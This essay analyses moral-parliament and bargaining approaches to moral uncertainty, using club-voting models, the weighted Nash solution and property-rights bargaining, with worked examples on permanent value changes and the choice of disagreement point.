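Economists have studied groups that vote on their own membership. Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, assumes a fixed order of seniority, so a club of ten always consists of the ten most senior people. At each date, the current members choose the club's next size by majority vote, knowing that whoever is then in the club will vote on the size after that. Roberts also assumes that the less senior people are, the more they favour a larger club.

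Under these assumptions, the member in the middle of the seniority order always gets the outcome they prefer. The club either only grows or only shrinks until it reaches a size that it keeps.

That size need not be the median member's favorite. In one of Roberts's examples, with numbers filled in, a club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12. This member loses 1 unit in each period the club stays at 13. But a club of 12 would have a different median member, who would cut it to 10, where the first member would lose 4 units in each period. Moving to 12 would therefore give the first member one ideal period followed by a permanent loss of 4 units per period. The first member prefers to stay at 13 if the next period matters at least a quarter as much as the present one.

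Roberts warns that sizes maintained in this way are fragile. They are stable against changes in only one direction, so unexpected shocks are likely to dislodge them.

Whether a club grows or shrinks also depends on what its members share. If they split the cost of something they can all use, the median member always gains from a slightly larger club, because the saving outweighs the small change in policy. If they divide a fixed benefit, each member wants the smallest club that still includes them, so the median member would like to remove the less senior half. If the median member would accept later exclusion in return for one period in a smaller club, a large club halves at each vote until it reaches a stable size. Otherwise, a club twice as large as a stable one is also stable, because the median member can foresee being removed in a later cut.

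A moral parliament that divides a budget resembles the second kind of club. Its theories have no seniority, but some of them can be ordered. Roberts gives the example of the European Union expanding eastwards, where the more easterly members are keener to expand further. Moral theories could similarly be ordered by how many kinds of creature they count as morally important. Delegates for vertebrates might welcome delegates for all animals as allies against pork, but still keep them out if the larger parliament would go on to admit delegates for plants. The comparison is loose, because the ban on pork has no obvious place in this order and theories with unequal numbers of seats are not much like individual club members.

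Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extend this reasoning to constitutions in general. In one of their examples, an absolute ruler would prefer a constitutional monarchy, because the middle class would invest more under it. But the middle class would then have enough power to introduce full democracy, which the ruler likes least. A patient ruler therefore keeps absolute power, although both sides would prefer the constitutional monarchy. Their general result assumes that people are patient and that their preferences do not lead the group back to an arrangement it has left. An arrangement is then stable if no group with enough power to change it prefers another stable arrangement, even if such a group prefers an unstable one.

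This gives the bloc with 60 per cent of the seats a reason to consider later admissions before it votes on the first. It can safely admit one theory with a tenth of the seats, because it would still have 54 per cent and could refuse a second of the same size, which would reduce it to 48.6 per cent. If later admissions were automatic after the first, the bloc would refuse the first too.

### How large a ruling group can last

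The economists' clubs grow when members want to share costs or gain allies. Gafni adds another reason to extend voting rights: larger groups may make better decisions. The model has a series of ruling groups, each containing all the members of the smaller ones, and each group decides by majority vote. Members of the ruling group share the spoils of power equally, and outsiders get none. Everyone, including outsiders, also benefits when the group makes the right decision. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half and independent of the others, so a majority of a large group is very likely to be right.

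If people care only about spoils, the only stable groups have one or two members, because a bare majority of any larger group would gain by expelling the rest. If they care only about good decisions, everybody gets a vote, except that one person stays out when the number of people is even.

With mixed motives, several sizes can be stable. Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and spoils count for 60 per cent of a person's utility and good decisions for 40 per cent. Gafni's formula gives these values:

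| Size of ruling group | Chance of a right decision | Value to a member | Value to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 217 | 99.9% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A lone ruler has no reason to share power, and a group of three is also stable. A group of five could shrink or grow. Three of its members would gain by expelling the other two, but all five would gain slightly by expanding the group to 217 members, which Gafni finds is the stable size for a large committee. Which group survives therefore depends on where the society starts and which motion comes first. When spoils count for 90 per cent, no large committee is stable.

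Delegates in a moral parliament seem to have little reason to expect that more members would improve its decisions. A delegate who is certain of its own theory doesn't expect to learn anything about morality from the others' votes. Delegates also share the agent's factual beliefs, so extra voters add no independent evidence about the facts. The remaining consideration is the spoils, which give delegates a reason to prefer a very small group. The agent has a reason to keep several theories, since it thinks any of them might be right, but its delegates don't share that reason.

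### One theory or ten?

A parliament that votes on membership needs a way to decide what counts as one theory. Under the favourite-theory rule, that decision can determine which theory controls the parliament. Suppose an agent has 40 per cent credence in theory A, 35 per cent in B and 25 per cent in C, and B and C are nearly identical. If B and C count as one theory, it has 60 per cent and controls the parliament. If they count as two, A controls it, and A's delegates can reject any motion to merge B and C.

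Under proportional chances voting, the classification makes no difference as long as B's and C's delegates vote alike, since their preferred option has a 60 per cent chance either way. Newberry and Ord count this in the parliament's favour. If B and C want slightly different things, they still have a 60 per cent chance of getting something close to what both want. They lose that chance if the lottery is only a fiction and the option with the most votes wins, since A's 40 votes then beat B's 35 and C's 25.

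Copies are also harmless under the weighted Nash solution, which raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that splitting a theory's credence between two identical copies leaves the product unchanged, because the powers add up to the original one. This depends on the copies dividing the original weight between them. If two theories with equal weights bargain over a budget, each gets half, but if the first is replaced by two copies that each have its full weight, the copies together get two thirds.

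Rules meant to protect small theories can reintroduce the problem of a theory gaining seats by being split or copied. If every theory gets at least one seat, splitting a one-seat theory into five versions could give it five seats. If every newcomer automatically gets 10 per cent of the seats, two copies admitted one after the other would hold 19 per cent. A safer rule gives a family of similar theories a share of seats equal to the agent's total credence in that family, however many members it has.

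### Theories nobody has thought of yet

Some theories have no delegates because nobody has thought of them. A parliament that met before anyone had argued that animal welfare matters would have had no delegates who cared about the clams. An agent that suspects it is in a similar position can give, say, 10 per cent credence to the possibility that the true theory is still unknown.

The agent could appoint ten trustees to fill those seats. They would have little basis for a view on linguine, but they could oppose motions that make admission harder, use up all the money or cannot be reversed. Even that would take some guesswork, since an unknown theory might demand immediate action. The agent would also have to choose and instruct the trustees itself, because a majority bloc would pick trustees who sided with it.

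Setting aside a tenth of the agent's budget for future theories would involve less guesswork. A newcomer could then take its share without reducing anybody else's, though a bloc with 55 per cent of the votes would still prefer to give it money and no vote. Roberts suggests studying clubs with a similar division between voting and non-voting members, since existing members may want the benefits of a larger club without the decisions its larger electorate would make. Roberts expects existing members to tend to prefer non-voting newcomers, but adds that new voters could sometimes improve decisions even for existing members.

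Reserving seats might also make delegates more willing to look for new theories. Suppose the known theories hold 90 of the 100 seats, including 54 for A, and the other ten are in reserve. A search has an 80 per cent chance of finding the true theory if it is one nobody has thought of, and otherwise finds nothing. A's delegates are certain that their theory is true, so they expect the search to fail. A failed search would reduce the agent's credence in an unknown theory from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent and raise A's share from 54 seats to nearly 59. Every other bloc would expect a similar gain, so all of them would vote for a free search. If the agent had reserved no seats, the known theories would already hold all 100, and they could only lose seats through a search.

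## A bargain over a permanent change of values

One bloc can take power from another by winning a vote, but a bargain needs every party's consent. If bloc A, with 60 per cent of the agent's credence, wants permanent control of the agent, bloc B can refuse unless it gets something in return.

This protects the delegates but may not protect the agent. Even if every delegate welcomes a permanent deal, the agent could later come to believe a theory whose delegates gave up their influence.

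### The weighted Nash solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop voting altogether and treat the moral theories as players in a bargaining problem, where everyone could gain from cooperating but the players want different agreements. The players can agree on any option or on a lottery over several options, and each values a lottery at its average. If they can't agree, they get the disagreement point. The weighted Nash solution is the option *a* that maximises

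(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

There are *n* theories. For theory *i*, *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in it, *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on the theory's own scale, and *d*ᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point on the same scale. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the agreement. An option is eligible only if no theory would do better under disagreement. The mathematician John Nash's original 1950 solution has no exponents and treats all players alike.

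Suppose that in the earlier dispute, where A and B each value the compromise at 0.8, both get 0 if talks fail. The compromise scores 0.8^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 0.8. A's favourite scores zero because B gains nothing from it, and a 60–40 lottery between the two favourites scores about 0.51. The compromise remains the solution until the agent's credence in A's theory passes 80 per cent, when the solution becomes a lottery between the compromise and A's favourite. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's similar example, where the compromise is worth 0.7 to each theory, it is the solution at any credence between 30 and 70 per cent.

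The formula doesn't need a common scale for the theories, so using bigger numbers for a theory's scores doesn't give it more influence. If we multiply all of B's scores by 100, every option's product rises by the same factor, 100^0.4, and the ranking of the options stays the same. If we add 50 to all of B's scores, the 50 cancels out when we subtract the disagreement point.

Each theory needs its own scale, on which it ranks gambles by their average value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that some theories, such as those that judge a gamble by its worst outcome, have no such scale. They also concede that they don't know how to include these theories.

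### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most revealing example is about Jenny, who has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 50 per cent in a common-sense theory. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second:

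| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Support homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, killing one person is 1 unit better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is 19 units better than supporting homeless people. Under the common-sense theory, letting two die is 19 units better than killing one, and supporting homeless people is 1 unit better than reducing extinction risk. Under each theory, the stakes are therefore 19 times as high in one decision as in the other.

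If Jenny makes the decisions separately, this difference has no effect. Let *q* be the probability that she kills the one person, and assume disagreement would give each theory the worse of its two results. Utilitarianism then gains *q* and the common-sense theory gains 19 × (1 − *q*). With equal credences, the Nash product is the square root of 19 × *q* × (1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is one half. The 19 scales the product equally for every *q*, so it doesn't change which *q* is best. The same calculation applies to the money, so Jenny flips a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory gets 0 on average.

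If Jenny takes the decisions together, the theories can trade. Suppose disagreement is now worth −10 to each theory, the lowest score it gives any option on the Pareto frontier. Letting two people die and reducing extinction risk gives each theory a gain of 19, so the product is 361. The two coin flips give each a gain of 10, so the product is 100. Either theory's favourite combination leaves the other with no gain, so the product is zero. Jenny therefore lets the two people die and spends the money on extinction risk. Each theory gets 9, one less than the most it could have had.

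With the same disagreement point, this compromise is still the solution when Jenny's credences are unequal, as long as her credence in each theory is at least 5 per cent.

Plant describes a more ordinary case, in which a student has 40 per cent credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60 per cent in one that favours poverty relief. The student has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Splitting a career 40–60 would probably mean failing at both jobs. If the theories' representatives bargain over both decisions at once, they might agree that the student should specialise in one field and donate much more to the other.

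### Every later decision at once

A permanent change of values combines all of an agent's later decisions into one. Jenny, for example, could become someone who never kills to save a larger number and always gives to reduce extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not discuss changes like this, but delegates in their model would probably find them attractive. The delegates could include in one large deal anything they could achieve through separate deals, and the large deal would give each delegate more chances to concede something that matters little under their theory.

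It also leaves the agent no way to correct a mistake. Suppose Jenny makes the compromise permanent, and her credence in the common-sense theory later rises to 99 per cent. A new bargain over the same options, with the same disagreement point, would give the money to homeless people with probability 0.8. Under the permanent compromise, all the money still goes to reducing extinction risk, although she has only 1 per cent credence in the theory that supports this.

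The last deal is also when a strong theory has the least reason to accommodate a weaker one. Plant asks why a theory with more credence would not simply overpower a weaker one, and suggests it is because the weaker theory owns part of the agent's future resources and could refuse to cooperate later. That threat has no force when the stronger theory is about to settle everything permanently, because the weaker theory will have no later chance to refuse.

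### Objections to bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious problem that Jenny's answer depends on how she groups her decisions. Nobody can bargain over every decision in a lifetime, so a usable method should give roughly the same answer for smaller groups of decisions as for all of them together. Bargaining does not do this, and any grouping smaller than a whole lifetime seems arbitrary to them.

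Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes if the units in Jenny's table are comparable across theories. Averaged across the theories, letting the two die and reducing extinction risk are each better than the alternative by 9 units, whether she makes the two decisions together or separately.

But it matters where the common units come from. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare bargaining with a version that rescales the theories so that their scores have an equal spread. If Jenny did this separately for each decision, the killing would count equally under both theories, and so would the money. Both decisions would be ties, and the 19 would again make no difference. She can avoid this by rescaling once over a much larger set of options, but that brings back the problem of how to weight those options. Kaczmarek and colleagues also cite unpublished work by the philosopher Harry Lloyd that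 finds a version of the grouping problem in this family of methods. The objection therefore seems to distinguish the two approaches less than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest.

Their other main objection concerns James, who has a fixed budget to divide between poverty relief and animal welfare. One of his theories puts poverty far ahead, the other puts animals far ahead, and both value each extra dollar as much as the last. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. Many donors in his position would rather split the money, and bargaining appears to justify doing so. If a share *x* goes to poverty and James has credence *p* in the theory that favours it, the product is proportional to *x*^*p* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *p*). This is largest when *x* equals *p*, so if he has 60 per cent credence in that theory, he gives 60 per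 cent of the money to poverty relief.

However, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of sending the whole budget to poverty and a 40 per cent chance of sending it all to animals gets the same score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin to decide where all the money goes. They consider the reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would be split anyway. They think this solves a coordination problem among donors but doesn't settle what one uncertain person should do.

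The formula uses only each theory's average gain, so it scores the split and the lottery the same. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of those gains. Because a logarithm rises more and more slowly, the formula favours options that give every theory a reasonable average gain, but a gamble that leaves those averages unchanged doesn't affect the score.

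This is a bigger problem for permanent changes. If two theories value control of the budget in the same linear way, the formula gives the same score to sharing every future budget 60–40 and to holding one draw for permanent control of them all, even though the draw leaves one theory with nothing for the rest of the agent's life.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They thought the best reason to disagree was that maximising is more prone to fanaticism. In one of their examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, maximising leads her to spend nearly all her time and money on relieving insect suffering. Bargaining is less likely to have this result, since inflating one theory's stakes doesn't change the solution, though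 an improbable theory would still win under some disagreement points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were unsure whether fanaticism is really a mistake. In the 2024 journal version, they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Theories that own property

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a form of bargaining modelled on a market. As in Plant's model, each theory owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence, and can spend it as it likes. Theories make a deal only if both gain from it, and otherwise each spends its share. James therefore splits his budget without any bargaining, and neither theory has a reason to exchange the split for a coin toss.

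Trade matters when the theories would otherwise fund programmes that work against each other. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people and which favours contraception. On each theory's own scale, spending all her savings on its preferred programme is worth 10, spending them on the opposing programme is worth −10, and spending them on malaria nets is worth 3. Without a deal, half the money goes to each theory's programme and the effects cancel out, which is worth 0 on both scales. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on nets, which is worth 3 on both.

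Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula without exponents, because credence already determines each theory's share. They say this choice is unimportant for their purposes, but it makes the result depend slightly on how we count theories. If Jane counted total utilitarianism as two identical theories, each with half its share, its gain would appear twice in the product, and about 1 per cent of her savings would move from nets to the fertility programme.

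They answer the grouping problem by defining an agent's options as the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide what to do about both the killing and the money, so she should treat them as one choice and accept the compromise. Almost nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the theories rarely have to bargain over everything.

This principle works well for people. But software that could rewrite its own values might be able to settle a lifelong policy in one step, and under the same principle, its moral theories should then bargain over that policy as a whole. The agents most able to make an irreversible deal would therefore have the most reason to consider one.

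When a decision can't be divided into shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. The theories can make deals before the draw. In one case, the agent could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and has 10 per cent credence in a theory that recommends it. No deal would help both this theory and its rival, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this result plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative with a fictional draw, like Newberry and Ord's, in which the option with the highest chance always wins.

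The choice between these versions would matter a lot for a permanent change. Suppose A has 60 per cent credence, B has 40, and no compromise is better for both than a draw. With real tickets, B has a 40 per cent chance of permanent control, whereas under the alternative A always gets it.

### Can a theory sell its future?

If theories own shares of later budgets, they may gain from trading those too. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an agent with equal credence in two theories and two budgets of 100 units, one now and one later. The first budget matters much more to one theory, and the second matters much more to the other. If each theory spends its own half of both budgets, each gets a value of 750. If they exchange halves, so that each controls all of the budget that matters more to it, each gets 1,100.

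Such trades can leave a theory with no share of later budgets. Suppose an agent will have ten yearly budgets of 100 units, with theory A controlling 60 per cent of each and theory B 40 per cent. A values every unit equally, while B thinks a unit spent on its cause this year does twenty times as much good as a unit spent later. B offers its share of all nine later budgets in exchange for A's 60 units this year. If credences stay the same, A ends up with 900 units instead of 600, and B's value rises from 1,160 to 2,000 on its own scale. Nash's unweighted formula selects this deal, and B would give up even more for A's 60 units if it had more to offer.

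Suppose the agent also plans to study B's theory next year, with the same 80 per cent reliability as the study of A's theory described earlier. B's delegates expect their theory's credence to rise to 61 per cent on average, so they expect to give up about 549 later units instead of 360. They still accept, because the 60 units they get now are worth 1,200 to them. A's delegates expect the study to go against B, but they would still get about 234 later units for their 60, so they accept too.

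If the study supports B, the agent's credence in B's theory rises to about 73 per cent. What happens to the remaining 900 units depends on whether the sale still counts:

| How the agent treats the sale | A's later units | B's later units |
|---|---|---|
| The sale is final | 900 | 0 |
| The agent recalculates the deal from its new credences | 532 | 368 |
| The agent ignores the sale and follows its new credences | 245 | 655 |

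If the sale is final, a theory with 27 per cent credence controls everything. Lloyd rejects this, arguing that an agent should not be governed by "the dead hand of her past credences". Under Lloyd's proposal, the agent asks what the theories would have agreed if it had always had its present credences and evidence, which gives the middle row. With 73 per cent credence from the start, B would have owned most of the first budget and needed only A's 27 units. Any price between 27 and 545 later units would have benefited both, and the halfway price is about 286. A keeps those 286 units on top of its own 245.

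Recalculation lets the agent respond to what it learns, but it can be unfair to a theory that made a sensible deal. In another of Lloyd's examples, an agent has one budget of 100 units now and a 20 per cent chance of a second. One theory, which we can call the worried theory, rates what its rival would do with half of the second budget as very bad. As insurance, it lets the rival decide how to spend the entire first budget in return for control of about 75 units of the second budget, if there is one, instead of 50.

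If the second budget arrives, Lloyd's agent recalculates the deal as if its arrival had been certain all along. The worried theory would then have been in a much weaker bargaining position, because it would have had to give up more to insure against a certain loss, so it gets only about 55 units. On its own scale, having no deal is worth 0 in advance and the original contract is worth about 36. With the recalculation included, the contract is worth about −33, so the worried theory should have refused it.

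It accepts because Lloyd stipulates that theories believe their contracts about later choices will be "rigorously enforced". Lloyd sees no inconsistency in this, since each new choice gets a new model and the old one goes out of date. Still, the delegates expect the agent to keep to these contracts, which it will not always do, much like the delegates who bargain believing that a fictional lottery is real.

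A contract that specifies in advance what happens if credences change would not need this. A and B could agree that B gets its share of the later budgets back if the study supports B's theory. B will welcome this, and A can accept it because A's delegates see only a 20 per cent chance of that result. They would still expect to get about 103 later units for their 60. The delegates' certainty makes them undervalue moral research, but it also means they expect to lose little by promising that the agent can change its mind.

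Philanthropists have a similar reason to avoid commitments they can't reverse. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, divides its money among several worldviews and says one advantage is that it can adjust if its best guess changes. An agent that rewrites its values may lose that ability even if its contract has a clause for returning shares. The clause depends on a later credence, so it has no effect if the agent has deleted its credences or no longer cares enough about the question to finish the study.

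## The same bargain with different disagreement points

A theory's delegates can refuse any deal that would end its influence, but refusing only helps if they can accept the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Two agents with the same theories, credences and options can therefore rewrite their values in opposite ways if they assume different disagreement points.

When a house sale falls through, the seller keeps the house. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories have no obvious equivalent, because their bargaining is only a metaphor. They suggest looking for a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which contrasts the Nash product with a simple sum of utilities, treats the choice as a minor assumption, arguing that scoring a failure to agree is much like scoring any other action. That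 seems right once the agent has decided what failure would mean, but that decision can determine which theory gets everything.

### Dividing control of the agent

Suppose an agent has 75 per cent credence in theory A and 25 per cent in theory B, and the two theories are bargaining over permanent control of the agent's values. A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. Each theory values an outcome at its own share, from 0 for elimination to 1 for full control.

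If breakdown is worth *d*₁ to A and *d*₂ to B, the Nash solution maximises

(*x* − *d*₁)^0.75 × (1 − *x* − *d*₂)^0.25.

At the best *x*, a tiny shift of control in either direction leaves the product unchanged. This requires 0.75/(*x* − *d*₁) = 0.25/(1 − *x* − *d*₂), so A's gain over breakdown is three times B's. The two gains add up to 1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂, which gives

*x* = *d*₁ + 0.75 × (1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂).

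Each theory gets what it would have received if bargaining had broken down, and the theories divide the rest in proportion to their credences. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, A's share is set to 0 or 1, respectively.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points. The agent could assume that each theory gets its worst available result, even if no single option is the worst for both. It could assume random dictatorship, weighted by credence. Or it could use something unrelated to the list of options, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were not a consideration. Kaczmarek and colleagues add the market version, where each theory spends its own share of the agent's resources. The same bargain then has these results:

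| If talks fail | Value of breakdown to A, B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst result | 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A random draw picks the theory in charge | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Each theory controls its own share | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| An efficient status quo continues | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A wasteful status quo continues | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
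| The agent does nothing, which A dreads | −3, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent does nothing, which B dreads | 0, −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent does nothing, which both dread | −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The top three rows give the same result for different reasons. Under the worst-case assumption, the theories bargain over all the control and divide it by credence. Random dictatorship and separate shares already divide it by credence, so the theories have nothing left to bargain over.

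With an efficient status quo, neither theory can gain unless the other loses, so they change nothing, whatever the agent's credences. The split would stay 50–50 even if the agent became 99 per cent confident in A. In the wasteful status quo, a fifth of the possible value goes unused, and credence determines only how the theories share that fifth. Even at 99 per cent credence, A would get only about 0.7.

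### When breakdown is worse than defeat

A theory values breakdown below zero if it prefers its rival's permanent control to failed talks. For example, an agent might be managing the response to a series of epidemics, and will do nothing if its theories can't agree. By A's count, the agent would save 1,000,000 lives under A's control, 900,000 under B's and 600,000 if it did nothing. One unit on A's scale is the 100,000-life difference between A's control and B's, so inaction, which saves 300,000 fewer lives than B's control, scores −3. B considers inaction exactly as bad as A's control, perhaps because A would use methods that B forbids, so B scores it 0. The formula gives *x* = −3 + 0.75 × 4 = 0, so A gets no control of the agent, even though the agent thinks A is three times as likely as B to be true.

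This outcome is tolerable by A's standards, since B would save nine tenths of the lives that A would. But it is odd that a theory should lose influence for being accommodating. A's delegates are in a weak bargaining position because they rate B's control nearly as highly as their own, and so rate inaction as much worse than either. If they had rated B's control no better than inaction, A would have kept 75 per cent. The arrangement is also permanent, so A could lose more than expected if its delegates have underestimated how much they will disagree with B later.

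The smaller theory loses all control much sooner. If breakdown is worth 0 to A, B loses all control once breakdown is worth −1/3 or less to B. In general, when breakdown is worth 0 to its rival, a theory with credence *p* loses all control at −*p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold is −1 for a theory with 50 per cent credence, −1/9 for 10 per cent and −1/99 for 1 per cent. The threshold is closer to 0 when breakdown is worth more to the rival. If it is worth 0.5 to A, B loses all control at −1/6.

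A disaster that is equally bad for both theories still changes the 75–25 split. If the value of breakdown falls from 0 to −0.5 for each theory, the total they can gain by agreeing rises from 1 to 2. A gets three quarters of that gain, or 1.5, which takes it from −0.5 to 1, or full control. B gets the remaining 0.5, which takes it only to 0.

As breakdown gets worse, bargaining comes closer to maximising expected choiceworthiness. The formula in effect averages the logarithms of the gains, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over a short stretch far from zero. If breakdown is a thousand units below elimination for both theories, the solution nearly maximises the credence-weighted sum of their scores, on scales where breakdown is equally bad for both. The theory with more credence then takes everything. An agent that bargains with a catastrophe as its disagreement point has in effect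 adopted a common scale for its theories, which the bargaining approach was meant to avoid.

A theory that ranks breakdown above its own elimination survives any agreement, however low its credence and however many other theories there are, because no agreement can leave a theory worse off than breakdown would. A theory that ranks the two equally also survives, as long as some agreement would benefit every theory, because eliminating it would give it no gain and so make the product zero.

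However, the guarantee holds only on average, so a theory can come out of the bargain with a 25 per cent chance of full control, then lose the draw and have none. If a theory needs continuing influence, its delegates would have to bargain for a share of control instead of a chance at all of it.

### The condition for a fanatical result

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition for elimination while discussing fanaticism. An agent can choose *a*₁, which a probable theory favours, or *a*₂, which an improbable theory favours, or a lottery between them. According to their result, the agent chooses *a*₂ for certain if

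*p*₂/*p*₁ > [(*u*₁(*a*₁) − *u*₁(*a*₂)) / (*u*₁(*a*₂) − *u*₁(*d*))] × [(*u*₂(*a*₂) − *u*₂(*d*)) / (*u*₂(*a*₂) − *u*₂(*a*₁))].

The left side compares the credences. The first fraction on the right is small if, on the probable theory, the two options differ little in value but breakdown is much worse than *a*₂. The second compares how much better *a*₂ is than breakdown with how much better it is than *a*₁, both on the improbable theory. Each fraction uses only one theory's scale, so the condition needs no common unit.

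In the control example, *a*₁ is full control for A and *a*₂ is full control for B. The condition becomes 1/3 > (1 − *d*₂)/(−*d*₁), so *d*₁ must be below −3 if *d*₂ is 0. A also loses everything when *d*₁ is exactly −3, so the sign should strictly be ≥ instead of >. The condition applies only if A prefers *a*₂ to breakdown. Otherwise the first fraction is negative and the inequality holds automatically, although A's delegates would never accept *a*₂.

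If the agent has only 1 per cent credence in B, and breakdown is worth 0 to B, then B takes full control only if breakdown is worth −99 or less to A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases of apparent fanaticism meet this condition. Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient, probably doesn't meet it if her fallback is to do nothing with her resources. Doing nothing is about as useless as a life devoted to insects on her common-sense view, and about as useless as her ordinary projects on the insect-centred view. Breakdown is therefore worth roughly 0 to both theories, and a 1 per cent credence in the insect-centred view gives insects about 1 per cent of her resources.

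An improbable theory could also do well because breakdown suits it. If breakdown is worth 0.9 to B and 0 to A, any agreement must give B at least 0.9. With 1 per cent credence, B ends up with 0.901. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention this possibility, but do not work out the numbers. This possibility seems the more realistic danger for an agent whose present habits already favour a theory it has mostly stopped believing.

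### An application nobody wants

The worst-case disagreement point has a different weakness, because it depends on which options are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. He is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do, and he has four applications:

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
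| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rank the rat study below the cash and the disease programme, so Abdullah should presumably choose as if nobody had submitted it.

With equal credences, we can leave out the exponents and multiply the gains. Without the rat study, the worst scores are 10 and 0. The disease programme gains 5 under one theory and 9 under the other, so its product is 45. The cash and the leaflets each leave one theory with no gain, so their products are zero and the disease programme wins. If we include the rat study, the worst all-species score drops from 10 to −50. The products are then 60 × 10 = 600 for the cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme, so Abdullah sends the cash. No lottery beats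 the winner in either case.

The rat study raises the humans-only theory's score from 9 to 10 and lowers the all-species theory's from 15 to 10. Humans-only delegates therefore have a reason to invite applications that horrify their opponents, even if they don't want to fund them. But the solution only starts to move from the disease programme towards the cash when the worst all-species score falls below −30, and it becomes the cash alone at −40.

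Some versions of maximising expected choiceworthiness have the same problem. If Abdullah rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, the disease programme beats the cash by 0.7 to 0.5 without the rat study. When the rat study is included, the cash wins by about 0.93 to 0.91.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose looking for the worst scores only among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat study. They note that the same restriction would repair the rescaling, so they consider the two approaches about equally good here.

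The remedy works for this application but is easy to get around. Suppose the researchers revise their study so that it would cure slightly more migraines, and it now scores 10.1 on the humans-only theory and still −50 on the other. Since it has the highest humans-only score, it is on the Pareto frontier. The worst scores are again −50 and 0, and the cash wins.

Random dictatorship ignores the original rat study, because it is nobody's favourite. But the revised study becomes the humans-only theory's favourite, so breakdown now means an even chance of leaflets or rat experiments. The all-species theory's average falls from 15 to −15, and the cash wins here too. If the fallback is to make no grant, and this scores 0 on both theories, neither study makes any difference:

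| If talks fail | Three serious applications | With the original rat study | With the revised study instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score among all options | disease programme | cash | cash |
| Worst score on the Pareto frontier | disease programme | disease programme | cash |
| Random dictatorship | 78% disease programme, 22% leaflets | no change | cash |
| No grant | disease programme | disease programme | disease programme |

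A fallback that doesn't depend on the list of options is the hardest to manipulate in this way. In a bargain over an agent's permanent values, the list could be very long, and for almost any theory it will include an appalling option. Delegates could add to the list without inviting new applications, just by pointing out an option the agent had overlooked.

### Counting credence twice

Credence can affect a bargain by determining what each theory gets if talks fail and by setting the exponents in the bargaining formula. Using it for both can reduce a low-credence theory's share far below the agent's credence in it.

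This doesn't show up when control is divided along a straight line, because random dictatorship then leaves nothing to bargain over. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* used a curved example instead. The possible scores for two theories, *u*₁ and *u*₂, fill a quarter circle, where neither score is negative and *u*₁² + *u*₂² is at most 1. We can interpret this as dividing a budget when each theory's score is the square root of its share. The first part of a theory's share raises its score the most, so a quarter of the budget is worth half as much as the whole.

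The agent has 90 per cent credence in one theory and 10 per cent in the other. Random dictatorship is therefore worth 0.9 and 0.1, while the worst result for each theory is 0. There are three ways to use the credences:

| Where credence enters | Larger theory's score | Smaller theory's score | Smaller theory's part of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 8.4% |
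| Exponents only | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.16 | 2.6% |

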